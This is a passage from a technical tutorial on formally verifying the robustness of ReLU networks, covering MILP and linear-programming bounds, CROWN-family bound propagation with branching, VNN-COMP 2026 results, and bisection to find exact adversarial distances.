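In the small network at r = 1, l = −2.5 and u = 1.5. The plain relaxation allows the rival a score of 2.25, so it cannot rule out an adversarial example. If the program also requires h1 + h2 ≥ 2, the inequality above forces x1 to be at least 1/6. Since x2 lies between −1 and 1, both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 must then be at least −0.83. Raising l from −2.5 to −0.83 shrinks the triangles and limits the rival's score to 1.71, below the required 2. This second round of bounds therefore proves, without branching, that the network has no adversarial example within radius 1.

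### The full integer bound

The verifier can also keep the binary variables when it maximises and minimises z. If the solver finishes, this gives the unit's true range. In the small network, the rival's true maximum is 2r − 0.5 for r above 0.25, and it reaches 2 at the exact distance of 1.25.

| Radius r | Interval arithmetic | Linear program | Full integer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
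| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 1.25 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The table gives each method's upper bound on the rival's score. Computing the last column amounts to solving the original problem, which illustrates the method's weakness. In the worst case, the time to bound a unit grows exponentially with the number of unstable units before it, so the method is fast in early layers but can be as hard as the main search in late ones.

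The solver doesn't have to finish, however, because its best bound is valid throughout the search. According to the *Core Operations* page of MIPVerify's documentation, when the solver reaches the time limit, the verifier compares the best bound found so far with the interval bound and keeps the better one. The default time limit is 20 seconds per bound.

### How much the tighter bounds are worth

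In *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) computed both linear-programming and full integer bounds for 96 MNIST networks, allowing up to an hour for each bound. The two kinds of bound were very similar, but the linear programs took far less time. In the worst case, a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units, a linear-programming bound was twice the size of the integer bound. The difference grew exponentially from layer to layer.

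They then used the bounds in threshold problems at an l∞ radius of 0.18, again with an hour for each. The solver solved the most problems to optimality with the integer bounds, followed by the linear-programming bounds, but it came within 1% of the optimum on more problems with the linear-programming bounds. The hour did not include the time taken to compute the bounds, so the comparison favours the integer bounds. On shallow networks, a formula even cruder than interval arithmetic, which gives every unit in a layer the same bound, did about as well as the others. Badilla and colleagues suggest using the crude formula for the first layers, linear programs for the middle layers and integer programs for the deepest layers.

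Plate and colleagues compared linear-programming bounds with interval arithmetic on 1,080 networks. Linear programming roughly halved the average interval width and increased the share of stable units by 5.5 percentage points. On problems that the solver finished with both kinds of bounds, it took 57% as long with the linear-programming bounds. The number of problems solved within the five-minute limit hardly changed. These networks approximated functions of two variables, and the task was to minimise the output over the whole input range, so the gains may differ for small perturbations of an image.

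*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether good enough bounds could make the search unnecessary by solving the linear programs for every unit of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster with 1,000 nodes. On MNIST networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the attack distances were still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radii.

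Weak attacks could explain part of that gap, but a comparison with MIPVerify suggests that the relaxation causes much of it. On an adversarially trained network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the linear programs gave an upper bound of 61.6% on the adversarial error at radius 0.1. A faster method that only approximates the linear programs gave 71.3%. MIPVerify, with an hour per image, lowered the bound to 34.4%. On a network of the same shape trained explicitly to keep such bounds tight, the linear programs gave 17.2%, close to the exact value of 14.5%.

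*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes this limit with a tighter relaxation of single neurons that fast verifiers can use. However, no efficiently computable relaxation is exact for every network, so complete verifiers still branch.

### Progressive tightening

Many units don't need a linear program at all, because interval arithmetic already settles their sign. Tjeng and colleagues therefore use the slow method only where the fast one fails, a procedure they call progressive bounds tightening. For each ReLU, MIPVerify goes through these steps:

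1. Compute u by interval arithmetic. If u ≤ 0, the unit is off, so stop.
2. Compute l by interval arithmetic. If l ≥ 0, the unit is on, so stop.
3. Compute u by a linear program and keep the smaller of the two upper bounds. If it is at most 0, stop.
4. Compute l by a linear program and keep the larger of the two lower bounds. If it is at least 0, stop.
5. Otherwise the unit is unstable. Give it a binary variable and use the best l and u in its inequalities.

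The early exits don't weaken the program, because once u is at most 0, the program contains y = 0 whether u is −0.1 or −5. The list can also include methods between the two in speed and tightness, such as the linear bound propagation that newer verifiers use. It can also end with the full integer program.

Suppose the small network had one more ReLU, with input h1 + h2 − 2. At r = 0.7, interval arithmetic gives u = −0.2, and the procedure stops at step 1. At r = 0.8, it gives l = −2 and u = 0.2, so the input could have either sign, but the linear program in step 3 lowers u to −0.35. The unit is therefore off, and the verifier skips the second linear program. At r = 1, the linear program lowers u only to 0.25, so the unit receives a binary variable. Its input actually never exceeds −0.5 at that radius, which solving the full integer program would prove.

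### Ruling out rival classes

The same bounds can remove classes from an untargeted problem, just as they remove values from a max-pooling unit. If the upper bound on one class's logit is no greater than the lower bound on another's, the program can leave out the first class and its binary variable.

MIPVerify also starts with the fast method here, bounding every logit by interval arithmetic. It then eliminates the classes that cannot have the highest logit and solves linear programs only for the rest. On the network with 4,804 ReLUs at radius 0.1, this eliminates 6.57 of the ten classes on average. If the lower bound on the original class's logit is above the upper bound on every other class's logit, the verifier can answer the threshold query without a search. The small network's radii of 0.75 and 0.917 come from this test, because the true class always scores 2 and the other class is eliminated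 as soon as its upper bound falls below 2.

Bounding each logit separately loses some precision, because the two logits may take their worst values at different inputs. Salman and colleagues instead minimise the true class's lead over each rival class, with one linear program per rival. In the small network this makes no difference, since the true class's logit is constant.

### When the radius is unknown

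All these bounds depend on which perturbed inputs are allowed. A threshold query fixes the radius in advance. When a program minimises the distance instead, there is no preset radius, so the bounds must hold over a region that is certain to contain the nearest adversarial example.

According to MIPVerify's *Single Image* documentation page, the default region is the entire set of valid inputs. This is always safe, but few units keep the same sign over such a large region.

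The user can instead set a cap on the size of the perturbation. If the cap is at least as large as the exact distance, the program finds the same minimum. If the cap is too small, the program has no solution, which proves that the cap is a certified radius. A badly chosen cap can therefore waste time, but it can't produce a wrong distance.

The MIPVerify tutorial tries several caps on a small MNIST network in a search for the smallest l∞ change that turns a 7 into a 9. The exact distance is 0.046.

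| Cap on the l∞ change | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.046 | 41 s |
| 0.05 | 0.046 | 14 s |
| 0.03 | no solution | 0.6 s |

A cap just above the exact distance made the computation three times as fast. In another run, a cap of 0.15, more than three times the exact distance, did not speed up the search.

The distance found by an attack is always a large enough cap, as with the limit ε ≤ 1.5 in the program for the small network, so there is no need to guess one. The same cap on each coordinate is valid for l1 and l2, since a perturbation of size d in either norm changes no coordinate by more than d, but it may not help. For the same 7 and the same target, the exact l1 distance is 4.64, and a limit of 4.64 per pixel excludes nothing when pixels only range from 0 to 1.

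The tutorial also compares the three bounding methods on this problem without a cap. The whole computation took 52 seconds with interval arithmetic, 44 seconds with linear programs and 360 seconds with integer programs. About 300 of those 360 seconds were spent computing the bounds, and the search that followed was no faster than with the other two methods. All three methods left the search with the same 60 binary variables, so the extra computation did not make any more ReLUs stable over the full range of valid images. This is only one image, but it illustrates why the region over which the bounds are computed matters as much as the bounding method.

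### What each measure contributes

Tjeng and colleagues tested how much each of these measures helped by switching them off one at a time on the network with 4,804 ReLUs, at an l∞ radius of 0.1. Times are means per image, and the fifth column counts the cases in which the solver had to solve a linear program during the search.

| Switched off | Bounding | Search | Total | Mean cases | Timed out |
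|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 1.91 | 0% |
| progressive tightening | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 1.91 | 0% |
| restricted input domain | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| separate l and u | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 1,279 | 3% |

With all features enabled, the verifier spends nearly all its time computing the bounds. For more than 95% of the images, the solver then finishes without branching on any variable.

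Without progressive tightening, the verifier uses linear programs from the start. The final bounds are just as tight, so the search explores the same number of cases. The verifier spent the extra four seconds solving linear programs for units whose signs it could have determined with interval arithmetic.

In the third row, the verifier computes bounds that hold for every valid image and only afterwards restricts the perturbation to 0.1. These bounds don't depend on the test image, so the verifier can compute them once and reuse them. The table leaves out this initial computation, which took 3,593 seconds, or about 0.36 seconds per image over the 10,000 images of the MNIST test set. The time saved is small compared with the time added to the search, which takes about 700 times as long because, over all valid images, far fewer units have a provable sign and the triangles are larger.

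In the last row, a single M per unit replaces l and u. The looser relaxation of one layer loosens the bounds on the next, so fewer units there have a provable sign, and the looseness carries into every later layer. Bounding slows down the most, taking about 1,300 times as long, probably because many more units need linear programs and these programs are harder to solve.

None of the four earlier MILP verifiers that Tjeng and colleagues reviewed restricted the input domain when computing bounds, and only one used separate values for l and u. They infer from this that MIPVerify would be at least ten times as fast as that one and several orders of magnitude faster than the other three. They could not test this because none of the four had public code. The speedups may also depend on the network. The network in the table was trained to keep a linear-programming bound tight, which makes it unusually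 easy to verify with bounds alone.

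## Splitting neurons with fast bounds on graphics processors

MIPVerify spends most of its time solving linear programs, and linear-programming solvers gain little from graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast at multiplying large matrices. The leading complete verifiers now get most of their bounds from matrix multiplications instead. These bounds may be looser than a linear program's, but a verifier can compute them for thousands of cases per second.

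### Working backwards from the output

For the threshold query at an l∞ radius of 1.2 in the small network, x1 ranges from −1.7 to 0.7 and x2 from −1.2 to 1.2, so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between l = −2.9 and u = 1.9. No adversarial example lies within this radius if the rival's score, h1 + h2, stays below 2.

Linear bound propagation encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation, and the lower line passes through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1:

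αz ≤ y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With these lines, the verifier carries a bound from the output back to the input:

1. Write the score as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Here it is h1 + h2.
2. Replace each output that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each output that has a negative weight with its lower line. Here both weights are positive, and both upper lines are 0.396(z + 2.9).
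3. Substitute the weighted sums that enter the layer, here x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. The x2 terms cancel, which leaves h1 + h2 ≤ 0.792·x1 + 2.296.
4. In a deeper network, repeat steps 2 and 3 for each earlier layer.
5. Maximise the resulting linear function over the allowed inputs. The maximum is its value at the unperturbed input plus the radius times the dual norm of its coefficients: 1.9 + 1.2 × 0.792 = 2.85.

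A linear program gives the same bound on this network. Since 2.85 is above 2, the query stays open.

Step 2 needs l and u for every unstable ReLU. The verifier computes them by the same procedure, starting with the first layer and treating each hidden unit as an output.

Fast-Lin is the version of this method that gives both lines the same slope, u/(u − l), so the upper and lower bounds share most of their arithmetic. In the experiments of *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, it certified an average l∞ radius of 0.031 in 0.16 seconds per image on an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 units, while linear programming certified 0.034 in 20.8 seconds.

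### Adjusting the slopes

CROWN, a successor to Fast-Lin, allows the lower line to have any slope from 0 to 1. The slope affects the result whenever the verifier needs a lower bound on a ReLU's output. Suppose again that the small network has an extra ReLU with input h1 + h2 − 2. At radius 1.2, Fast-Lin's slope of 0.396 gives this input a lower bound of −3.35, and a slope of 1 gives −5.4. A slope of 0 gives −2, which is exact.

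The best slope for each unit depends on the rest of the network, so no fixed rule picks it for every unit. α-CROWN instead treats the slopes as adjustable parameters. It computes how the final bound changes with each slope and improves all the slopes by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts a network's weights. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop after a few steps.

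### Enforcing a split

If the bound is still too loose, the verifier splits an unstable ReLU into two cases, on and off. In each case the ReLU is linear and needs no relaxation. The split also restricts the inputs. For example, if h1 is on, x1 + x2 must be at least 0. A linear program can include this constraint directly, but CROWN and α-CROWN still maximise over the whole box of allowed inputs.

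Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, enforce the constraint with a multiplier. Suppose h1 is on and the verifier needs an upper bound on x1 − x2. Over the whole box the maximum is 1.9, at (0.7, −1.2), but h1 is off at that point. For any β ≥ 0, every input in the case satisfies

x1 − x2 ≤ x1 − x2 + β(x1 + x2),

because the added term cannot be negative there. The verifier then maximises the right-hand side over the whole box:

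| β | Upper bound on x1 − x2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 3.3 |

At β = 1 the x2 terms cancel and the bound is 1.4, the true maximum for this case. A multiplier that is too large makes the bound worse, but the bound remains valid. β-CROWN can therefore adjust both the multipliers and the slopes by gradient steps.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed l and u, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as a linear program that includes the split constraints. β-CROWN can also improve l and u during the same optimisation, whereas they are fixed in a linear program. In the example, l for x1 − x2 rises from −2.9 to −2.4 and u falls from 1.9 to 1.4. The smaller triangle lowers the bound on the score from 2.85 to 2.6 when h1 is on.

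The multipliers also expose impossible cases. At radius 0.4, x1 is at most −0.1, so h1 and h2 cannot both be on, although either can be on alone. With the same multiplier β for both splits, the bound on the score is

2·x1 + β(x1 + x2) + β(x1 − x2) = (2 + 2β)·x1 ≤ −0.1(2 + 2β).

This falls without limit as β grows, which proves that the case contains no inputs.

### The search loop

A verifier usually runs an attack first, since an adversarial example ends the query at once. If the attack fails, the verifier bounds the whole region and then repeats four steps:

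1. Take a batch of open cases and choose one unstable ReLU in each.
2. Split each case in two by fixing that ReLU on or off.
3. Bound all the new cases at once on the GPU.
4. Discard every case whose bound rules out an adversarial example, and return the others to the list of open cases.

If the list becomes empty, the radius is certified. The GPU can process many cases together because they use the same weight matrices and differ only in their splits, slopes and multipliers.

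At radius 1.2 the small network needs five bounds, here with l and u left at their original values:

| Case | Bound on h1 + h2 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| no split | 2.85 | split h1 |
| h1 off | 1.9 | discard |
| h1 on | 2.85 | split h2 |
| h1 on, h2 on | 1.4 | discard |
| h1 on, h2 off | 1.9 | discard |

Fixing h1 on does not lower the bound by itself. At (0.7, 1.2), the true value of h1 is 1.9, but the relaxation still allows h2 to be 0.95 when its true value is 0. Splitting h2 removes this error. The upper bounds at all three leaves of the tree are then below 2, so 1.2 is a certified radius, and the minimal adversarial distance lies between 1.2 and the attack distance of 1.5.

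The method is complete because a network has finitely many ReLUs to split. Once every unstable ReLU in a case has a fixed state, the score is linear and needs no relaxation. The best multipliers then give the exact maximum over the case or prove that the case is empty. Without multipliers, a fully split case could still have too high a bound only because the bound also covers inputs outside the case, and the verifier would need a linear program to resolve it.

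Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on 100 queries about a CIFAR-10 network, with a one-hour limit per query. Each query specified an image, an l∞ radius and a target class.

| Bounds | Branching rule | Mean time | Mean branches | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear programs | BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN | FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

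With the same branching rule, β-CROWN processed about 2,250 branches per second, while the linear-programming verifier took more than two seconds per branch. The linear-programming figures come from an earlier paper, whose verifier ran on ordinary processors, so hardware accounts for part of the difference. β-CROWN solved more than 90% of the queries within ten seconds. If a timeout counts as a full hour, the three timeouts in the last row account for 108 seconds of that row's 118-second average.

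As with a MILP solver, a search that stops early still gives a valid bound, often much better than the initial bound. On an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples, at an l∞ radius of 0.3, CROWN alone certified 1% of 200 test images. β-CROWN with splitting certified 70.5%, taking 21 seconds per image on average. An attack showed that no verifier could certify more than 76.5%.

### Choosing which neuron to split

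Splitting a ReLU that has little influence on the score doubles the number of cases but hardly lowers their bounds. The two branching rules in the table are designed to avoid such splits. BaBSR quickly estimates how much splitting each unstable ReLU would improve the bound, and picks the ReLU with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the few ReLUs that BaBSR ranks highest, computes the bounds each split would produce, and picks the best. In the table, switching to FSB halved both the mean time and the number of timeouts.

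According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), a version of FSB with a short list of candidates is the default in α,β-CROWN, the verifier developed from β-CROWN. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats FSB, which looks one level ahead, as a special case of a more general method in which the verifier simulates splits before choosing one.

A verifier can instead split the input region by halving the range of one coordinate. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as controllers. Images have too many coordinates for this, and *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives this as the reason for splitting neurons.

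### Cutting planes and other ways to shrink the tree

A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that removes solutions of the relaxation without removing any adversarial example. The search tree itself can supply such inequalities. At radius 1.2, the case where both ReLUs are on has a bound of 1.4, so it contains no adversarial example. Any adversarial example must therefore have at least one ReLU off. In terms of the MILP's binary variables,

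a1 + a2 ≤ 1.

The MILP also contains h1 ≤ 1.9·a1 and h2 ≤ 1.9·a2. Adding these gives h1 + h2 ≤ 1.9(a1 + a2) ≤ 1.9, which is below 2. The inequality from one discarded case therefore settles the rest of the region without another split. In a larger network, the verifier can apply the same inequality to every open case.

Ladner and colleagues describe two cutting-plane methods used in α,β-CROWN. GCP-CROWN makes general cutting planes usable in bound propagation, and BICCOS infers them from branch and bound. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, uses a related technique from logic solvers. When it rules out a combination of ReLU states, it records the conflict so that the search does not repeat it. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) applies learned conflicts to series of related queries. Bisection produces such a series, and a combination that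 is impossible within one radius is also impossible within any smaller one.

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes another recent addition to α,β-CROWN, which discards parts of the input region where the verifier has already ruled out an adversarial example. In the small network, the first linear bound on the score was 0.792·x1 + 2.296. This bound reaches 2 only where x1 is at least −0.37, so the verifier can discard inputs with a smaller x1. Recomputing l and u for the remaining inputs lowers the bound on the score from 2.85 to 2.49. Three more rounds lower it to 1.91, which certifies the radius without any split.

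Ehlers's linear programs had already used the fact that the answer must have changed. *Clip-and-Verify* replaces the external solver with a GPU procedure and also uses the constraints that come from splits. For example, if h1 is on, then x1 + x2 ≥ 0, and since x2 ≤ 1.2, the lower bound on x1 rises from −1.7 to −1.2.

General solvers are still used. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN uses a MILP solver on smaller networks after tightening the neuron bounds with α-CROWN. On small fully connected MNIST networks, Wang and colleagues instead spent 80% of the time budget solving integer programs for some of the neuron bounds, then used β-CROWN for the branching.

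### Where memory and tree size stop the search

Each round of splits can double the number of open cases. The MNIST network of Tjeng and colleagues had an average of 121 unstable ReLUs, and splitting that many would give a tree with 2^121 leaves. The search therefore succeeds only if the bounds settle most cases after a few splits. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that verifiers rely heavily on heuristics to prune these trees.

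Memory limits how many cases the GPU can process at once. Suppose a verifier bounds 10,000 units in terms of an earlier layer of the same size. For each case, the backward pass then needs a matrix of 100 million coefficients, which takes up 400 MB at four bytes per coefficient. A GPU with 24 GB of memory would hold at most 60 such matrices. Verifiers can save memory by leaving out stable units, or by reusing the bounds from before a split, which remain valid but are looser than new ones. Large networks required smaller batches in Agate, another verifier.

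### The 2026 competition

The verification competition VNN-COMP tests which problems these methods can solve. Ladner and colleagues ran 13 verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost, and most teams chose one with a 24 GB GPU. The regular track had 3,373 queries in 24 benchmarks, including image classifiers, aircraft controllers and text filters. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2021 and 2025, and solved 3,164 queries, or 94%. However, 1,080 of the solved queries came from one benchmark of text classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 units. Without that benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 91%.

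The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the ReLU benchmarks. Where the time limit could vary between queries, it is an average.

| Benchmark | Network | Perturbation | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 ReLUs, 5 inputs | ranges of aircraft states | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| CORA | 7 layers of 250 ReLUs | sets of images | 30 s | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | l∞ | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
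| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million parameters | l∞ | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| Certified training | 7-layer convolutional | l∞, 1/255 to 8/255 | 360 s | 38 of 60 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million parameters | from one pixel to all pixels | 1,200 s | 18 of 18 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved every property for it, though some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change. The certified-training networks are much smaller and were trained to be easy to verify, yet more than a third of their queries remained unsolved. These queries use radii of 2/255 or 8/255 of the brightness range for CIFAR-10 images and 1/255 for TinyImageNet images.

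These shares are also weak evidence about whole test sets, because the proposers selected the queries. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed images that plain CROWN could certify. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the certified-training benchmark, first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of the six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of these queries timed out, with rates from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks. Kaulen then chose queries of varied difficulty, including three timeouts from each network.

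The overall share also can't measure progress from one year to the next, because the benchmarks change. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 benchmarks in the regular track, eight fewer than in 2026.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, runs an attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. Comparing it with α,β-CROWN gives an idea of what the search adds. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs, so α,β-CROWN's advantage was mostly in proofs. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 queries. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, mostly by combining known techniques. On TinyImageNet it solved one more query than α,β-CROWN.

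All the image-robustness benchmarks use threshold queries at radii that their proposers chose, not exact distances. Finding the exact distance by bisection would add queries at radii just below it, which tend to be the hardest. In the small network, one bound is enough to answer the query at radius 0.9, but the basic search needs five bounds at radius 1.2.

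## Closing the gap between proofs and attacks

In the small network, a linear program certifies an l∞ radius of about 0.917, and the attack distance is 1.5. Bisection with a complete verifier narrows this bracket as follows:

| Radius queried | Adversarial example within it? | New bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 1.208 | no | 1.208 to 1.5 |
| 1.354 | yes | 1.208 to 1.354 |
| 1.281 | yes | 1.208 to 1.281 |
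| 1.245 | no | 1.245 to 1.281 |

These four answers shrink the bracket from 0.583 to 0.036, and six more would bring it below 0.001. Starting from zero instead of 0.917 would take only one more query, because every answer at least halves the bracket.

At 1.354 the verifier might return (0.75, 1.25), and no adversarial example is closer than that. The upper end would then be exact, but nobody would know this until the verifier proved that nothing closer exists.

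### Why timeouts cluster near the answer

Within a radius r above 0.25, the rival's score is at most 2r − 0.5. The verifier can answer "no" only if its upper bound is below 2, so the bound must be less than 2.5 − 2r above the true maximum. This allowance is 0.67 at radius 0.917, 0.083 at 1.208 and only 0.01 at 1.245. The small network has two ReLUs, and splitting both removes all the error, so the query at 1.245 is no harder than the one at 1.208. In a large network, each split may remove only a little of the error, so a smaller allowance means more splits.

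Just above the exact distance, adversarial examples are rare. In the small network, they fill 2.8% of the square of allowed inputs at radius 1.5, 0.6% at 1.354 and 0.06% at 1.281.

Suppose the query at 1.245 timed out. The bracket would stay at 1.208 to 1.281, but the search could still try 1.227 and 1.263, which are probably easier because they are farther from the exact distance of 1.25. If the verifier solved both, the bracket would shrink to 1.227 to 1.263. The search would then split into two, one for the largest radius the verifier can certify and one for the smallest radius at which it can find an adversarial example. Closing the gap between those two radii would take more time or a better verifier.

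In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues measured how often this happens. They searched for l∞ distances in 12 fully connected MNIST networks, using radii from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002 and allowing each query one hour on one processor core. Of 2,301 searches, 61 ended with an unanswered query inside the bracket. Most searches on their larger traffic-sign networks ended this way, and they attribute this to the difficulty of queries close to the boundary between safe and unsafe radii.

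Even a finished bisection leaves a small interval, and papers differ in which end they report. Bosman and colleagues report the lower end, so they record an exact distance of 0.0035 as 0.003. Carlini and colleagues report the upper end, which is the distance of an actual adversarial example.

### Running several queries at once

Different processor cores can test different radii at the same time. With two queries at a time, the search divides the bracket into three equal parts and tests both inner points. In the small network, these are 1.111, where the answer is "no", and 1.306, where it is "yes", so one round shrinks the bracket to the middle third. Six such rounds would bring its width below 0.001, compared with ten rounds if each ran only one query.

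Sometimes the answer to one query settles the other. If no adversarial example lies within 1.306, none lies within 1.111, and if one lies within 1.111, it also lies within 1.306. In either case, the search can cancel the query that is still running. Otherwise, it starts a new query elsewhere in the remaining range without waiting for the second to finish.

Bosman and colleagues tried this with up to 16 queries at a time. The table gives averages per search over the training images of the 12 networks.

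| Queries at a time | Queries needed | Elapsed time | Processor time | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.68 | 9,781 s | 10,162 s | 0.10 |
| 2 | 11.78 | 6,717 s | 12,750 s | 0.17 |
| 4 | 18.33 | 5,574 s | 19,582 s | 1.07 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 4,433 s | 27,234 s | 1.46 |
| 16 | 22.46 | 5,878 s | 15,657 s | 0.19 |

With 200 possible radii, ordinary bisection would need at most eight queries if every query got an answer. Searches averaged 12.68 queries, and one took 74, because a search has to try other radii whenever a query fails. Across all settings, about 9% of the queries failed, and nearly two-thirds of the failures came from running out of memory rather than time.

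Running two queries at a time cut elapsed time by 31% and raised processor time by 25%. Running eight at a time more than halved elapsed time but used 2.7 times as much processor time. Running sixteen was slower than running eight, probably because the queries had to share memory. All settings produced the same distances.

Parallel search is therefore useful for getting one image's distance quickly. For a whole test set, running ordinary bisection on many images in parallel is probably better, since it wastes no work on queries that another answer makes redundant. Bosman and colleagues went back to one query at a time when they used α,β-CROWN, because they found no practical way to cancel running queries on their GPU cluster.

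### Minimising the distance directly

Bisection repeatedly searches many of the same inputs. In the small network, the square of inputs for the query at 1.245 contains the whole square the verifier already cleared at 1.208. MIPVerify avoids this by minimizing the distance in a single mixed-integer program.

*Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted the threshold verifier Marabou, which implements the Reluplex algorithm, to do the same. Marabou fixes ReLUs on or off one at a time, solves a linear program for each case, and stops at the first adversarial example. The adapted version, MarabouOpt, instead minimises the distance in each case, and splits and drops cases as a MILP solver does.

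MarabouOpt's relaxation is looser than the triangle relaxation, however. It requires an undecided ReLU's output y to satisfy y ≥ z and y ≥ 0 and to stay within fixed limits, but it omits the triangle's sloping upper edge. For the small network with the perturbation capped at 1.5, this gives a lower bound of 0.25 when h1 is on and 0 when h1 is off, while the triangle gives 0.625 and 0.9.

Strong and colleagues compared MarabouOpt with MIPVerify and with bisection using ordinary Marabou, allowing two hours per problem. For MNIST, the task was to find the smallest l∞ change, up to 0.05, that makes the network classify an image as a chosen digit. The MNIST networks had 10 or 20 narrow layers and at most 800 ReLUs. For ACAS Xu, the task was to find the smallest change to one of the five inputs of an aircraft collision-avoidance network.

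| Problems | MIPVerify | MarabouOpt | Bisection with Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (200) | 61 solved | 14 solved | 29 solved |
| ACAS Xu (225) | 138 solved | 174 solved | 123 solved |

On the aircraft networks, direct minimisation solved 51 more problems than bisection with the same underlying verifier, but on MNIST it solved only half as many as bisection. Strong and colleagues call it surprising that bisection sometimes did better, and leave the reason open. It may be because each threshold query covers a smaller region, for which the verifier can compute tighter neuron bounds.

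If a MILP solver or bisection times out, the user still has lower and upper bounds on the size of the minimal perturbation, but MarabouOpt, as described, returns only a timeout, so the user learns nothing about that input.

Another advantage of bisection is that it works with any complete verifier, which is why Bosman and colleagues chose it. Researchers can therefore compute distances with GPU verifiers designed for threshold queries.

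### Testing an attack and a defence against exact distances

Carlini and colleagues used bisection to find out how close a strong attack comes to the exact distance, and whether a popular defence increases that distance. They took ten MNIST test images and tried to turn each one into every other digit, which gave 90 targeted problems. Their network had fewer than 100 hidden units, in layers of 24, and classified 97% of the test set correctly. They trained a second version on adversarial examples, a defence known as adversarial training.

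For each problem, they bisected with Reluplex from the Carlini–Wagner attack distance down to a tolerance of 0.001.

Reluplex could not handle the l1 norm, so they wrote each absolute value as

|t| = ReLU(2t) − t.

Using l1 distance instead of l∞ adds one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels, which makes every query harder. It also requires more queries, because l1 distances are larger. Starting from the mean attack distances on the normally trained network, bisection needs about 13 queries in l1 and 6 in l∞ to reach the same tolerance.

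The table gives the results for the problems that Reluplex solved. The last column shows how much the attack's distance exceeds the exact distance, averaged over problems.

| Training | Norm | Solved | Mean attack distance | Mean exact distance | Mean excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | l∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| normal | l1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| adversarial | l∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
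| adversarial | l1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Excluding the second row, which covers only six problems, the attack came within about 12% of the exact distance on average. In many cases, however, the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found. These large gaps also clustered by image. On the adversarially trained network, the exact l∞ distances for an image of a 9 were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack distances, depending on the target digit.

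In the worst cases, gradient descent first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and then settled in a local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues started the descent with a small step towards the nearest example, it converged to that example. A random first step did not help much. An attacker could therefore learn the useful direction only by solving the problem exactly.

The solved problems are also unrepresentative of the full set. For the normally trained network in l∞, the mean attack distance was 0.042 on the solved problems and 0.063 on all 90, which implies about 0.078 on the unsolved ones. The measured excess of 11.6% therefore comes mostly from images with nearby adversarial examples.

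To test the defence, they compared the two networks on the 35 l∞ problems that Reluplex had solved for both. Adversarial training raised the mean exact distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack distances rose by almost the same factor, from 0.042 to 0.18. That rise alone could have meant that training had merely made the attack less effective, but the exact distances rule this out for these 35 problems. The attack overestimated the exact distance by about the same proportion on both networks, so there was no sign that the defence worked only against the attack used in training.

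Adversarial training made the network less robust on 7 of the 35 problems, reducing the exact distance by 12.8% on average. The 35 problems also come from at most ten images, so they are weak evidence about the whole test set.

The defended network was much easier to verify, with 81 problems solved instead of 38 in l∞ and 64 instead of 6 in l1. Carlini and colleagues suspected that fewer of its ReLUs switched state between the original image and the adversarial example, but they found no significant difference.

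### How attacks look for nearby adversarial examples

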